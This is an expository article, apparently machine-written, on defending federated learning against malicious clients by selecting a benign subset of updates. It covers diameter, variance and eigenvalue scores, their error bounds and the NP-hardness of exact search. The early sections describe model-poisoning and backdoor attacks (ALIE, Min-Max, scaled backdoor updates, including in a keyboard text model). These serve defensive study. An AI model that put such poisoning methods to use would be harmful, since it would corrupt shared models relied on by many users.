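# Selecting a benign subset of clients for robust aggregation in federated learning

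## Malicious clients in federated learning and the subset the server wants

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stays with many clients, such as phones, sensors, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which merges them. In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) list real uses including next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, personalisation of Apple's Siri and credit rating of small enterprises at WeBank.

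The server in federated learning never sees the clients' training data, so it cannot directly check the model updates they send, and some clients may want to spoil the model. Robust aggregation methods combine the updates so that a minority of malicious ones cannot do much damage. One such method is subset selection, in which the server searches each training round for a group of updates that appears to contain no malicious ones, and averages only that group.

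### One round of federated averaging

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated averaging, the standard procedure. In each round, the server picks some of the clients and sends them the current global model. Each client trains the model on its own data, usually for several passes, and sends back the trained model. The server averages these models to produce the global model for the next round.

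Clients make several passes over their local data to save communication. McMahan and colleagues assumed that phones would upload at 1 MB/s or less and would take part only while charging and on unmetered wi-fi. By comparison, computing on the phone is a negligible burden. Extra local training cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 against the usual method of computing a single gradient per client per round. The broadcast also matters because it starts the clients from the same values. Averaging two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random values gave a bad result. When the two had started from the same values, their average had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone.

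It is convenient to write the round in terms of changes, as Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, do. A client's update is its model after local training minus the global model it received:

update of client i = (local model of client i) − (global model)

new global model = (global model) + (step size) × (average of the updates)

With a step size of 1, averaging the updates gives the same result as averaging the models. An update is a list of numbers, one for each model parameter. One of the small image networks in the 2016 experiments had 1,663,370 parameters, so each update was a point in 1,663,370-dimensional space. Subset selection chooses among these points.

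McMahan and colleagues (2016) left clients that send corrupted updates out of scope and weighted each client by its number of training examples. A server that cannot see the data cannot easily check that number. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists among known abuses a client that trains on a small dataset but claims it is large. Work on malicious clients usually starts by giving each of the n updates received an equal weight of 1/n.

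### What malicious clients can do to an average

One such client is enough to take control. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that if the server combines updates by multiplying each one by a fixed non-zero weight and adding them up, a single malicious client can make the result equal any vector U. For the plain average the proof is one line. The client sends

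n × U − (sum of the other updates)

and when the server adds everything up and divides by n, the other updates cancel and U remains. Suppose nine clients send the value 1 for some parameter and a tenth client wants the average to be −5. It sends −59, and the average is (9 − 59)/10 = −5. Changing the weights does not help as long as they are fixed in advance. A weight of zero for the attacker would solve the problem, but, as Blanchard and colleagues note, the server would first need to detect which client that is.

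*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 federated learning platforms from companies and universities. All 14 supported federated averaging, but only three listed an aggregation rule designed to resist malicious clients.

An attacker's method depends on its aim. An untargeted attack tries to make the model work badly for everyone. The crudest version is sign flipping, in which the client sends the negative of its honest update and pushes the model toward higher loss. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (Shome and Eiers, 2026) describes subtler attacks and concludes that malicious updates "need not be obvious outliers". ALIE ("A Little Is Enough") estimates the mean and standard deviation of the benign values for each parameter and shifts its own values by a small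 multiple of that deviation, so that each value looks plausible. Min-Max pushes the malicious update as far as it can while keeping its distance to every benign update within the largest distance between two benign ones.

In a backdoor attack, the model works normally except on inputs the attacker has chosen. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) introduced backdoors planted through model updates. Its examples include an image classifier that labels cars with a racing stripe as birds, and a keyboard model that completes certain sentences with the attacker's word. The attacker trains its copy of the model on the normal task and the backdoor together, then multiplies its update by roughly the number of clients in the average so that averaging does not dilute it.

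This is a practical form of the one-line proof, in which the attacker subtracts the other clients' updates. An attacker normally can't read those updates, but late in training the benign ones nearly cancel, so a single client can bring the average close to U in one round by sending n × U.

Backdoors can also persist after the attackers stop participating. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of such attacks, reports an experiment on two text models in which attackers were active for 200 rounds and training continued for another 200 without them. The backdoor worked more than 95% of the time and stayed at that level until training ended. On one model, accuracy on the ordinary task fell by a little over 3 percentage points when the attack began, then recovered.

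Untargeted and backdoor attacks place different demands on a selection rule. An untargeted attack has to move the average away from the benign clients' average, so a rule that keeps the two close defeats it almost by definition. A backdoor may need only a small shift in a few directions, repeated over many rounds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues raised the related objection that the robust rules of their day aimed to ensure convergence and did not protect the model's integrity. They also found that one of these rules, Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, made their attack stronger.

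The field uses "Byzantine" in two senses. Chen and colleagues reserve "Byzantine attack" for untargeted attacks. Most theoretical papers follow older work on distributed computing and call a client Byzantine if it departs from the protocol in any way, for any reason. This broader sense includes clients with no hostile intent, such as the free-riders described by Raj and colleagues, who send made-up updates to avoid the computation. *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) treats sign flipping as a model of a malfunctioning device. The cause makes no difference to the server, since a malfunctioning device and an attacker can send the same update.

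### The threat model

A threat model lists what an attacker can and cannot do. *Near-Optimal Resilient Aggregation Rules for Distributed Learning* (Yi, You and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard one. The server is honest. Up to f of the n clients are malicious, and the server has no information about which. Malicious clients can send anything, but they cannot corrupt other clients or alter or block their messages. The limit f is below n/2 because a malicious majority could pass itself off as the benign group. Usually the server also has no raw client data and no clean test set of its own, as in *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*.

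Malicious clients may collude, which rules out some plausible defences. Blanchard and colleagues considered a server that keeps the one update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. This works against a single attacker, but two or more can always defeat it. All but one of them send very distant vectors, which drag the mean of all the updates away from the benign clients. The last attacker sends exactly that mean. The server picks this update because the mean of a set of points has the smallest total squared distance to them.

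In a Sybil attack, which Raj and colleagues also cover, one attacker registers many false clients and can make them collude. The number f therefore has to count identities rather than the people who control them.

Papers make different assumptions about how much the attackers know. Shome and Eiers let them coordinate and see the current global model. Blanchard and colleagues go further and let them see the aggregation rule and every benign update before they send their own. Chen and colleagues object that this is impractical, because a client that waits to read every other update must wait for the slowest client and may then miss the deadline to send its own.

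Chen and colleagues also object that attack papers often assume 20% to 50% of clients are malicious, even though breaking into devices on that scale is expensive. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) had already argued that the assumed percentages do not hold in production systems. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, several attacks that had looked reliably strong either stopped working under more realistic conditions or visibly damaged the model's normal performance.

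These are good reasons not to treat the success rate of a laboratory attack as the risk to a real deployment, but they are weaker reasons for dropping the worst-case model, because a guarantee that holds against all-knowing attackers also holds against ignorant ones. However, a server that prepares for f attackers leaves out f updates in every round, so if there are fewer than f attackers, it leaves out some benign updates.

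Most work also assumes that the server is trustworthy, but it may try to learn about clients' data or fall under someone else's control, as Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle*. Some systems therefore use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of many updates. The server then has no individual updates to select from.

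### Choosing a group without labels

The server then has to choose n − f of the n updates to average, aiming to exclude the attackers and get close to the benign clients' average. This is the largest number of updates it can safely assume are benign. Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues (2025) formulate the problem this way in *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* and choose the group whose updates have the smallest total squared distance to their own average.

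Excluding attackers is a slightly different goal from getting the average right. A malicious update that equals the benign average does no harm if it is included. Dropping a benign client with unusual data is a loss, even if every attacker is dropped too, because its update may be the only source of something the model should learn. Some attackers also can't be identified from a single round by any method. In the mimic attack, described by Zhang and colleagues, malicious clients send exact copies of one benign client's update. The server can't tell the copies from the original, and the harm comes from counting that client several times.

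Ideally the server would select the group of clients most clearly separated from the attackers, but it cannot measure that separation because the updates arrive without labels. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) describes aggregation as combining honest and malicious inputs "without knowing which is which". The server therefore has to use a criterion it can compute from the updates alone, such as how tightly a group clusters. The guarantee also has to change, because any n − f of the updates might be the benign ones. Bareilles and colleagues ask that the server's output be close to the average of every such group, relative to how spread out that group is.

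These defenses rest on the hope that harmful updates are also easier to detect. Shome and Eiers describe a trade-off in which a small perturbation is hard to detect but does little to the model, while one large enough to matter is more likely to be noticed. They tested their own method only on clients with similar data, where benign updates should lie close together. Some perturbations can still harm the model without being obvious, and even a small example can produce one.

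### A seven-client example

In an example round, the server receives n = 7 updates, of which at most f = 2 are malicious. The model has two parameters, so each update is a point on a plane. Clients A to E are benign, and their updates average (1, 1). Clients F and G are malicious and collude, both sending the same update, which is (4, 1) in the "near" case and (2.5, 1) in the "inside" case.

| Client | Near case | Inside case |
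|---|---|---|
| A (benign) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| B (benign) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| C (benign) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| D (benign) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| E (benign) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| F (malicious) | (4, 1) | (2.5, 1) |
| G (malicious) | (4, 1) | (2.5, 1) |
| Plain average of all seven | (1.86, 1) | (1.43, 1) |
| Distance from the benign average | 0.86 | 0.43 |

The attackers make up two sevenths of the round, so the plain average lies two sevenths of the way from the benign average to their updates. In the near case their updates are 3 units from the benign average, which gives an error of 0.86. In the inside case they are 1.5 units away, which gives 0.43. At 300 units the error would be about 86, and it grows without limit with distance, but almost any filter would throw out an update that far from the rest.

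Two malicious clients in seven is 29%. That would be a large share for a service running on millions of phones, but some published tests use higher ones. Shome and Eiers used 9 malicious clients out of 25 (36%), and Karakulev and colleagues went up to 9 out of 20 (45%). In a consortium of seven hospitals, a single compromised member would make up 14% of the clients in a round.

There are 21 ways to choose five updates out of seven, and only one of them, A to E, leaves out both attackers. Some of the others give a larger error than averaging all seven updates. If the server in the near case kept B, D, E, F and G, the average would be (2.6, 1), with an error of 1.6, almost twice that of the plain average. Dropping two benign clients raises the attackers' share of the average from two sevenths to two fifths.

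In the near case, the benign updates furthest from F and G are A and C, at a distance of 4.12. This is a visible sign of trouble, because no two benign updates are more than 2.83 apart. In the inside case, the sign is gone. A and C are still the furthest from F and G, but the distance is now 2.69, less than the 2.83 between A and D. The attackers meet the Min-Max condition because they are closer to every benign client than some benign clients are to each other.

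## Choosing what counts as the best subset

A server that judges groups of updates by how tightly they cluster needs a precisely defined score. It then averages the group with the best score. Published rules use a group's diameter, radius, variance or spread in its widest direction. The server could also look for the split with the largest gap between the updates it keeps and those it drops. These scores often pick the same group, but they differ in which malicious updates they can let through and in what can be proved about the result.

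In the formulas below, S is a group of n − f updates, x_i is the update from client i, avg(S) is the group's average, and ‖v‖ is the length of a vector v.

### Ways to score a group

Minimum diameter averaging (MDA) keeps the group whose two most distant members are closest together.

diameter(S) = the largest ‖x_i − x_j‖ over all pairs i, j in S

In *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022), Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues trace the rule to a 1985 paper by the statistician Peter Rousseeuw. El Mhamdi and colleagues reused it for machine learning in 2018. Another way to picture the rule is to link every two updates within some threshold distance of each other, and find the smallest threshold at which n − f updates are all linked to one another.

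A subset's diameter depends only on its most distant pair of updates. Attackers can therefore place their updates anywhere within that distance of the other members without increasing the diameter, which is what the Min-Max attack aims to do. If all f attackers send the same Min-Max update, any group that mixes them with n − 2f benign clients has a diameter no larger than the benign group's, so choosing the subset with the smallest diameter does not favor the benign group.

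Similarly, the server can choose the subset by radius, looking for the smallest ball that covers n − f updates. Yi and colleagues call this problem 1-center clustering with outliers.

radius(S) = the smallest r for which some point c lies within r of every update in S

The centre c need not be one of the updates. A group's radius is at least half its diameter and, by Jung's theorem, at most about 0.71 times its diameter, so the two scores usually rank groups similarly. With either score, all f attackers can submit the same update on the edge of the ball and pull the average towards it without enlarging the ball.

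The variance takes every member into account. Yi and colleagues call the search for the group with the smallest variance 1-mean clustering with outliers.

variance(S) = the sum of ‖x_i − avg(S)‖² over all i in S, divided by n − f

Karakulev and colleagues interpret this choice statistically. If benign updates are normally distributed around a common centre, the group with the smallest variance is the one that makes the data most likely. Attackers at the edge of a group increase its variance, but colluding attackers who all send the same update can make a group look tighter than the same number of benign clients would. This is because the variance of a group equals half the average squared distance between its members, and identical updates are at distance zero from each other.

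*On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) introduced smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA), which measures a group's spread one direction at a time. For a direction v, the server takes each member's distance from the group's average along v, squares it and averages the squares.

top eigenvalue(S) = the largest such spread over all directions v

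The name comes from linear algebra, where this number is the largest eigenvalue of the group's covariance matrix. Colluding attackers do the most damage by pushing together in one direction, which is the pattern this score detects best. They can still hide by pushing in the direction where benign updates differ most, because a push there stands out only if it exceeds the natural spread.

The four scores so far look only at the group the server keeps. The gap also depends on the updates it drops.

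gap(S) = ‖avg(S) − avg(the f dropped updates)‖

Choosing the subset whose average is farthest from the average of the dropped updates seems closest to the ideal of a clearly separated group, but it is unsafe on its own. The total squared distance of all n updates from their common average is the same however the server splits them. If the server drops f updates, this total equals the squared distances within the kept group, plus those within the dropped group, plus f(n − f)/n times the squared gap between the two averages. Maximising the gap therefore minimises the combined spread of both groups, including the one the server discards.

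Attackers can exploit this by placing their updates far apart. Suppose F moves to (1000, 1) and G to (−400, 1) in the seven-client example. Dropping F and either B or D then gives the largest gap, so G stays in. The average of the kept group is wrong by about 80, and the error grows without limit as F and G move further out. Choosing the subset by any of the four tightness scores would drop both attackers. Measuring the gap between the closest members of the two groups would also work here, but a single attacker whose update is next to a benign client's is enough to close that gap.

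### Why a tight group is close to the benign one

The tightness scores work even when the server keeps some attackers, because any two large groups overlap. Let S be the group of benign clients and S* the group the server keeps, both of size n − f. Together they cannot contain more than n clients, so they have at least

(n − f) + (n − f) − n = n − 2f

members in common. In a round with seven clients and two attackers, that is at least three. The server could have chosen S, so S* scores at least as well as S does.

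For the diameter, Farhadkhani and colleagues turn this into a bound in two steps. Take any member of S*, any member of S, and a client c that belongs to both. The path through c is at most diameter(S*) + diameter(S) long, which is at most 2 × diameter(S), so no member of one group is further than that from any member of the other. The two averages differ only because at most f members of S* replace at most f members of S. Each replacement moves the average by at most 2 × diameter(S) / (n − f), which gives

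‖avg(S*) − avg(S)‖ ≤ 2f/(n − f) × diameter(S)

The same steps work for the radius. Two members of S* are at most twice its radius apart, which is at most √2 × diameter(S), so the factor 2 becomes 1 + √2, or about 2.41.

For the variance, Karakulev and colleagues prove that the squared error is at most 4(n − f)/(n − 2f) times variance(S). The proof relates the two averages through each shared client, then averages over all the shared clients. The bound is simple but loose. With 100 clients and one attacker, the factor is still slightly above 4, although one attacker among 100 should do little harm.

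A sharper argument counts only the members that the groups do not share. Let k be the number of clients in S* that are not in S, so that k is at most f. Rearranging the two averages gives

(n − f − k) × (avg(S*) − avg(S)) = the sum of x_i − avg(S*) over clients only in S*, minus the sum of x_i − avg(S) over clients only in S

The right-hand side combines 2k vectors. Its squared length is at most 2k times the sum of their squared lengths, and that sum is at most the total squared distances in S* and S together, or 2(n − f) × variance(S). Setting k to its largest value, f, gives

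‖avg(S*) − avg(S)‖² ≤ 4f(n − f)/(n − 2f)² × variance(S)

Allouah and colleagues apply this argument to SMEA one direction at a time, and the same argument holds for the variance. With 100 clients and one attacker, the factor is now about 0.04.

Every version of the argument requires the selected subset to share at least one client with the benign subset, so f, the number of malicious clients, must be below half the total, n/2. If half the clients are malicious, they can form a separate group whose updates are as close together as the benign ones and arbitrarily far from them. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) states that no aggregation rule can bound the error once more than half the updates can be malicious.

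### Three guarantees and their limits

These bounds correspond to three standard definitions of a robust rule. For any n updates, each definition bounds the distance between the rule's output and the average of every group S of n − f updates. The bound depends on the spread of S, which the three definitions measure differently.

(f, λ)-resilient averaging: ‖output − avg(S)‖ ≤ λ × diameter(S)

(f, κ)-robustness: ‖output − avg(S)‖² ≤ κ × variance(S)

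(f, ξ)-robust averaging: ‖output − avg(S)‖² ≤ ξ × top eigenvalue(S)

The first definition comes from Farhadkhani and colleagues, the second from *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), and the third from the SMEA paper. The SMEA paper also writes κ for the third coefficient, but Yi and colleagues use ξ, which avoids confusion. A smaller coefficient means a better guarantee. When the benign updates are identical, their spread is zero, so all three definitions require the output to equal their common value, as in a majority vote.

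The third guarantee is the strongest. The top eigenvalue of a group is at most its variance, which is at most half the squared diameter, so a rule that is (f, κ)-robust is also (f, λ)-resilient with λ = √(κ/2). Converting resilience into robustness weakens the guarantee more, because one distant member can make the diameter large while the variance stays small.

Older work on MDA assumed that the random noise in a benign gradient, multiplied by √8 × f/(n − f), stays smaller than the true gradient, as *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) describes. With seven clients (n) and two attackers (f), the multiplier is 1.13, so the noise has to stay below 88% of the gradient's length. Training drives the gradient towards zero, so this condition tends to fail near the end. The newer definitions concern only the list of updates and hold in any round.

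No rule can make the coefficients arbitrarily small. Farhadkhani and colleagues and the *Fixing by Mixing* paper prove this with the same example, in which n − f clients send 0 and f clients send 1. The clients that sent 0 might be the benign group. Their spread is zero, so the output has to be exactly 0. But the benign group might instead consist of the f clients that sent 1 and n − 2f of the others. Its average is f/(n − f), its diameter is 1 and its variance is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². Since the output is 0, the error equals that average, and dividing by the spread gives

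λ ≥ f/(n − f) and κ ≥ f/(n − 2f)

Because the updates in this example are single numbers, their top eigenvalue equals their variance, so the second limit also applies to ξ.

| Rule (exact optimum) | Proven coefficient | Limit for any rule | n = 7, f = 2: proven / limit | n = 100, f = 5: proven / limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest diameter (MDA) | λ = 2f/(n − f) | f/(n − f) | 0.80 / 0.40 | 0.11 / 0.05 |
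| Smallest radius | λ = 2.41f/(n − f) | f/(n − f) | 0.97 / 0.40 | 0.13 / 0.05 |
| Smallest variance | κ = 4f(n − f)/(n − 2f)² | f/(n − 2f) | 4.44 / 0.67 | 0.23 / 0.06 |
| Smallest top eigenvalue (SMEA) | ξ = 4f(n − f)/(n − 2f)² | f/(n − 2f) | 4.44 / 0.67 | 0.23 / 0.06 |

MDA is within a factor of 2 of the limit, and the smallest-radius rule is within a factor of 2.41. For the smallest-variance rule and SMEA, the factor is 4(n − f)/(n − 2f), which is about 4 when attackers are rare, 8 when they are a third of the clients, and grows without bound as they approach half.

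Some well-known rules that do not average a large subset perform much worse than this. *Fixing by Mixing* gives an example in which half the benign clients send −1 and half send 1, and the attackers also send 1. The median is then 1, while the benign average is 0 and the benign variance is 1, so κ is at least 1 even with a single attacker among thousands of clients. Krum and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all updates) also output 1. To cover odd numbers of benign clients as well, Allouah and colleagues prove a weaker bound, that κ is at least 1/3 for all three rules.

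Most published robustness coefficients are upper bounds from proofs, so they need careful reading. Bareilles and colleagues define a rule's robustness coefficient as the smallest κ for which the guarantee holds, and establishing that value takes matching upper and lower bounds. With 100 clients and five attackers, the two proofs for the smallest-variance rule give upper bounds of κ = 4.22 and κ = 0.23.

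The coefficient also affects how well training can go. Allouah and colleagues analyse gradient descent with an (f, κ)-robust rule, where G² bounds the variance of the benign clients' gradients. After T rounds, the squared length of the benign gradient is at most 4κG² plus a term proportional to 1/T, so more rounds shrink only the second term. If the benign clients have identically distributed data, the λ guarantee is enough. In the convergence results that Yi and colleagues collect, the remaining error then comes from random sampling and shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

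All of this assumes that the server knows f, but in practice it usually has to guess. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) requires only that the assumed share of attackers be at least as large as the true share. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) shows that an overestimate is safe because a rule that is robust against a higher number of attackers is robust with the same coefficient against a lower number.

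However, preparing for more attackers than are present limits how accurate the rule can be. Suppose a server prepares for two attackers among seven clients when there are none. If five clients send 0 and two send 1, the rule has to output 0 in case those two are attackers, although the correct average is 2/7. The squared error is 0.4 times the variance, so κ cannot be below 0.4. In general, if a server prepares for g attackers when there are actually f, κ cannot be below g/(n − f − g).

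### The effect of many parameters

The variance sums the differences between client updates over every parameter, while the top eigenvalue measures only the variance along the direction where it is largest. The gap between them is small in a model with two parameters, but in a large model it can determine which subset is chosen.

Suppose nine of the 25 clients in a round are malicious, and the model has d = 1,663,370 parameters, like the image network of McMahan and colleagues. Benign updates differ from a common centre by independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each parameter. Each benign update then lies about √d, or 1,290, from the centre, and the noise in any two updates is almost perpendicular. If the nine attackers all send the centre shifted by 1,290 in the same direction, their updates are about as far from the centre as the benign ones, and about as far from each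 benign update as benign updates are from each other.

The diameter therefore cannot separate the attackers from the benign clients, and the variance favours the attackers. The squared distances from the group's mean add up to about 15d for the 16 benign clients, but only 10.5d for a group of seven benign clients and all nine attackers, because the attackers' updates are identical. A server that minimises the variance keeps the attackers, and its average moves about 725 in their direction, compared with 464 for the plain average of all 25 updates.

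Under SMEA, the server instead rejects the mixed group. The benign group's spread is about d/16 in every direction in which its members differ, while the mixed group's spread between the copies and the benign clients is 4.5 times as large. The selected group can include at most one of the nine copies, since a single copy looks like one more benign update. The example is idealised, because real updates vary more in some directions than in others, and attackers who know the high-variance directions can hide in them.

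SMEA's bound contains no factor for the number of parameters, d, because the overlap argument works separately in each direction. The spread of S* in any direction is at most the top eigenvalue of S, so the proof never adds up the directions. A bound based on the variance has to add them up, and the variance can be as much as d times the top eigenvalue. As Allouah and colleagues note, a κ from *Fixing by Mixing* therefore becomes a ξ of up to d × κ.

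In federated learning the loss is usually much smaller than d, because n − f updates can differ from their average in at most n − f − 1 independent directions. With 16 updates, the variance is at most 15 times the top eigenvalue, however many parameters the model has. A factor of 15 still matters when clients add random noise to every parameter for privacy, the case Allouah and colleagues designed SMEA for. The drawback is the amount of computation, since an exact search has to compute a top eigenvalue for every possible group.

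### The seven clients under each score

The seven-client example has only 21 groups of five, so all of them are easy to check. In both cases, the two leading candidates are the five benign clients, A to E, and the group of B, D, E, F and G. The sum of squared distances in the table is five times the variance.

| Score | Near case: A to E | Near case: B, D, E, F, G | Inside case: A to E | Inside case: B, D, E, F, G |
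|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diameter (smaller is better) | 2.83 | 3.00 | 2.83 | 2.00 |
| Radius (smaller is better) | 1.41 | 1.50 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| Sum of squared distances (smaller is better) | 8.0 | 9.2 | 8.0 | 3.5 |
| Top eigenvalue (smaller is better) | 0.80 | 1.44 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Gap (larger is better) | 3.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Error of the group's average | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.0 |

In the near case, with the attackers at (4, 1), the benign group ranks first on every score. The server therefore averages exactly that group, and its error is zero, compared with 0.86 for the plain average.

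In the inside case, with the attackers at (2.5, 1), the other group does much better on every tightness score, so using a different one would not have helped. The server drops A and C, keeps both attackers and outputs (2, 1). Its error is 1.0, more than twice the plain average's 0.43. This mistake cannot be detected from the updates alone, because the same choice would have been right if A and C had been the attackers.

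The result is still within the guarantee. MDA promises an error of at most 0.8 × 2.83 = 2.26 here.

The attackers can do more damage than in the inside case by moving as far out as they can without being excluded. Suppose F and G both send (x, 1). As long as the server keeps them alongside B, D and E, its error is 0.4x, so a larger x does more damage until the benign group becomes the tighter one. That happens at x = 3.33 for the top eigenvalue and the gap (error up to 1.33), about 3.77 for the variance (up to 1.51), and 3.83 for the diameter and the radius (up to 1.53). Beyond x = 3.83, all five scores exclude both attackers and the error is zero, while the error of the plain average, 0.81 at x = 3.83, keeps growing with x.

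## Why exact search fails at scale, and the rounds where it still works

In the seven-client example, the server could score all 21 groups of five and keep the best one. A larger round offers far more groups, because the server has to consider every way of leaving out f of the n updates:

number of groups = n! / (f! × (n − f)!)

| Updates n | Limit f | Groups of n − f | Time to check the diameter of every group |
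|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 45 | about a microsecond |
| 20 | 4 | 4,845 | 0.6 milliseconds |
| 25 | 9 | 2,042,975 | 0.25 seconds |
| 35 | 7 | 6,724,520 | 2.5 seconds |
| 35 | 14 | 2,319,959,400 | 8 minutes |
| 100 | 5 | 75,287,520 | 6 minutes |
| 100 | 20 | about 5 × 10²⁰ | 54 million years |

The times assume that the server has already stored the distance between every two updates and reads a billion of these distances per second.

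If attackers make up a fixed share of the clients, the number of groups to check grows exponentially with the number of clients. At a share of 20%, adding ten clients multiplies it by more than 100. If the number of attackers, f, stays small as clients are added, the number of groups grows much more slowly. With f = 2, there are 4,950 groups for 100 clients and 499,500 for 1,000.

Published experiments already reach sizes where exact search is difficult. Yi and colleagues trained with 35 clients, of which 3, 7 or 14 were malicious. With 14 malicious clients, a plain search for the subset with the smallest diameter would add eight minutes to each of their 1,500 rounds, or more than eight days to one training run. They compared their own rules with six baselines, which did not include MDA or SMEA.

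### Why a fast exact method is unlikely

A faster computer raises the limit by only a few clients. A better algorithm is also unlikely to avoid the exponential growth for most of the scores, because the search is NP-hard. An algorithm that solved an NP-hard problem in time that grows like a fixed power of the input size would also give fast algorithms for a huge family of other problems that researchers have failed to solve quickly despite decades of effort.

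Shenmaier (2013) proved this for the radius in *The smallest k-enclosing ball problem*. The proof starts from the clique problem, which is to decide whether a graph (a set of vertices, some of them joined by edges) contains k vertices that are all joined to one another. This problem is NP-hard even in regular graphs, where every vertex has the same number of edges, Δ. *Input Sparsity and Hardness for Robust Subspace Approximation* (2015) gives a short argument for this. Finding the largest set of vertices with no edges between them is NP-hard even if every vertex has exactly three edges. Removing all the edges and joining every pair of vertices that was not joined before turns that set into a clique, and the new graph is again regular.

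The reduction converts such a graph into a list of updates. Each vertex becomes a vector with one coordinate per edge of the graph, equal to 1 if the edge touches the vertex and 0 if it does not. Every vector then contains exactly Δ ones. Two neighbouring vertices share one edge, so their vectors have a 1 in common, and other pairs have none in common. This gives

squared distance = 2Δ − 2 for two neighbours, and 2Δ for any other two vertices

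A group of k vectors has the smallest possible diameter, √(2Δ − 2), exactly when all of its vertices are neighbours, which makes them a clique. The variance works in the same way. If a group of k vertices has e edges inside it, its total squared distance from its own average is

(k − 1)Δ − 2e/k

which is smallest when e is as large as possible, at k(k − 1)/2. The radius follows from the variance. The squared radius of a group is never less than its variance, and the two are equal when all members lie equally far from their average, as the members of a clique do. A server that could always find the tightest k vectors would therefore learn whether the graph contains a clique of size k.

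Two small graphs show how finding the tightest group of three updates determines whether a graph contains a triangle. Both have six vertices with three edges each, and each gives the server six updates with nine parameters. The first graph, a triangular prism, contains triangles, and its tightest three updates have a diameter of 2 and a total squared distance from their mean of 4. The second joins every vertex of one trio to every vertex of another, so it contains no triangle, and its tightest three updates have a diameter of 2.45 and a total squared distance of 4.67.

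In federated learning the server keeps n − f updates, which is more than half, while a clique of k vertices may be much smaller than half the graph. To handle this difference, the reduction adds N all-zero updates for a graph with N vertices and has the server keep N + k of the 2N updates. The server then leaves out N − k updates, which is fewer than half, as the threat model requires.

Any such group contains at least k of the vertex vectors, since there are only N zero vectors. The squared distance from a zero vector to a vertex vector is Δ, which is at most 2Δ − 2 when Δ is at least 2. The zero vectors therefore do not enlarge the diameter, and a group has a diameter of √(2Δ − 2) only if the graph has a clique of size k. Replacing a vertex vector with an unused zero vector always lowers the variance when Δ is at least 3. The group with the lowest variance then holds all N zero vectors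 and the vectors of the k vertices with the most edges among them, so finding it also answers the clique question. The same padding works for the radius when k is at least 3 and Δ at least 4, because the smallest ball around a clique then already contains the zero vector.

Shenmaier proved that the problem is strongly NP-hard, which means it stays hard even when all the numbers in it are small, here only zeros and ones. Yi and colleagues note that the same reduction shows the variance problem is strongly NP-hard.

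The minimum diameter is hard even to approximate closely. *Approximation and Inapproximability Results for Maximum Clique of Disc Graphs* shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a subset whose diameter is within a factor of about 1.15 of the smallest possible. This holds even if the algorithm may return about 1% fewer points than requested.

For SMEA, the known exact methods take time exponential in f. Allouah and colleagues give the worst-case running time as the number of groups times d³, where d is the number of parameters, and name this as a shortcoming for future work to address. *Many (most?) column subset selection criteria are NP hard* (2025) proves NP-hardness for the related problem of choosing a fixed number of columns from a matrix so that their norm is as small as possible. That norm measures how far the columns stretch from the origin in their widest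 direction, whereas SMEA measures the stretch from the group's own average, so the theorem does not apply to SMEA directly.

### Where the hardness stops

NP-hardness is a worst-case result, and the lists of updates used in the proof do not resemble real ones. It also does not rule out fast algorithms for several related problems.

Shenmaier notes that the radius problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of dimensions is fixed. In d dimensions, a smallest enclosing ball is determined by at most d + 1 of the points on its surface, so an algorithm can try every set of up to d + 1 points, or roughly n^(d + 1) candidates. On a plane, as in the seven-client example, that means sets of up to three. The diameter problem on a plane is also solvable in polynomial time, according to *Graph-Theoretic Solutions to Computational Geometry Problems* (2009), which described higher dimensions as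 open.

Model updates do not benefit from this. Any n points lie in a flat space of at most n − 1 dimensions, so 100 updates with a million parameters each behave like points in up to 99 dimensions, and every subset is again a candidate. The inapproximability result for the diameter applies even when the dimension grows only logarithmically with the number of points.

A server that accepts a slightly larger ball has a polynomial method for the radius. Shenmaier's approximation scheme finds a ball whose radius is at most 1 + ε times the smallest in time proportional to

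n^(1/ε² + 1) × d

This result is mostly theoretical because the exponent is so large. It is 5 for ε = 0.5 and 101 for ε = 0.1. With 20 clients, even ε = 0.5 needs 3.2 million × d steps, while the exact search checks 4,845 groups.

No scheme can avoid this kind of blow-up completely. In the clique reduction, the smallest squared radius of any group that is not a clique is at least 1 + 2/(k(k − 1)(Δ − 1)) times that of a clique. An algorithm whose running time grew only polynomially in 1/ε could set ε small enough to detect this difference, and so solve clique in polynomial time. Bandyapadhyay, Lochet and Saurabh (2023), in *FPT Constant-Approximations for Capacitated Clustering to Minimize the Sum of Cluster Radii*, prove a similar limit for covering points with two balls that can each hold only a fixed number of points.

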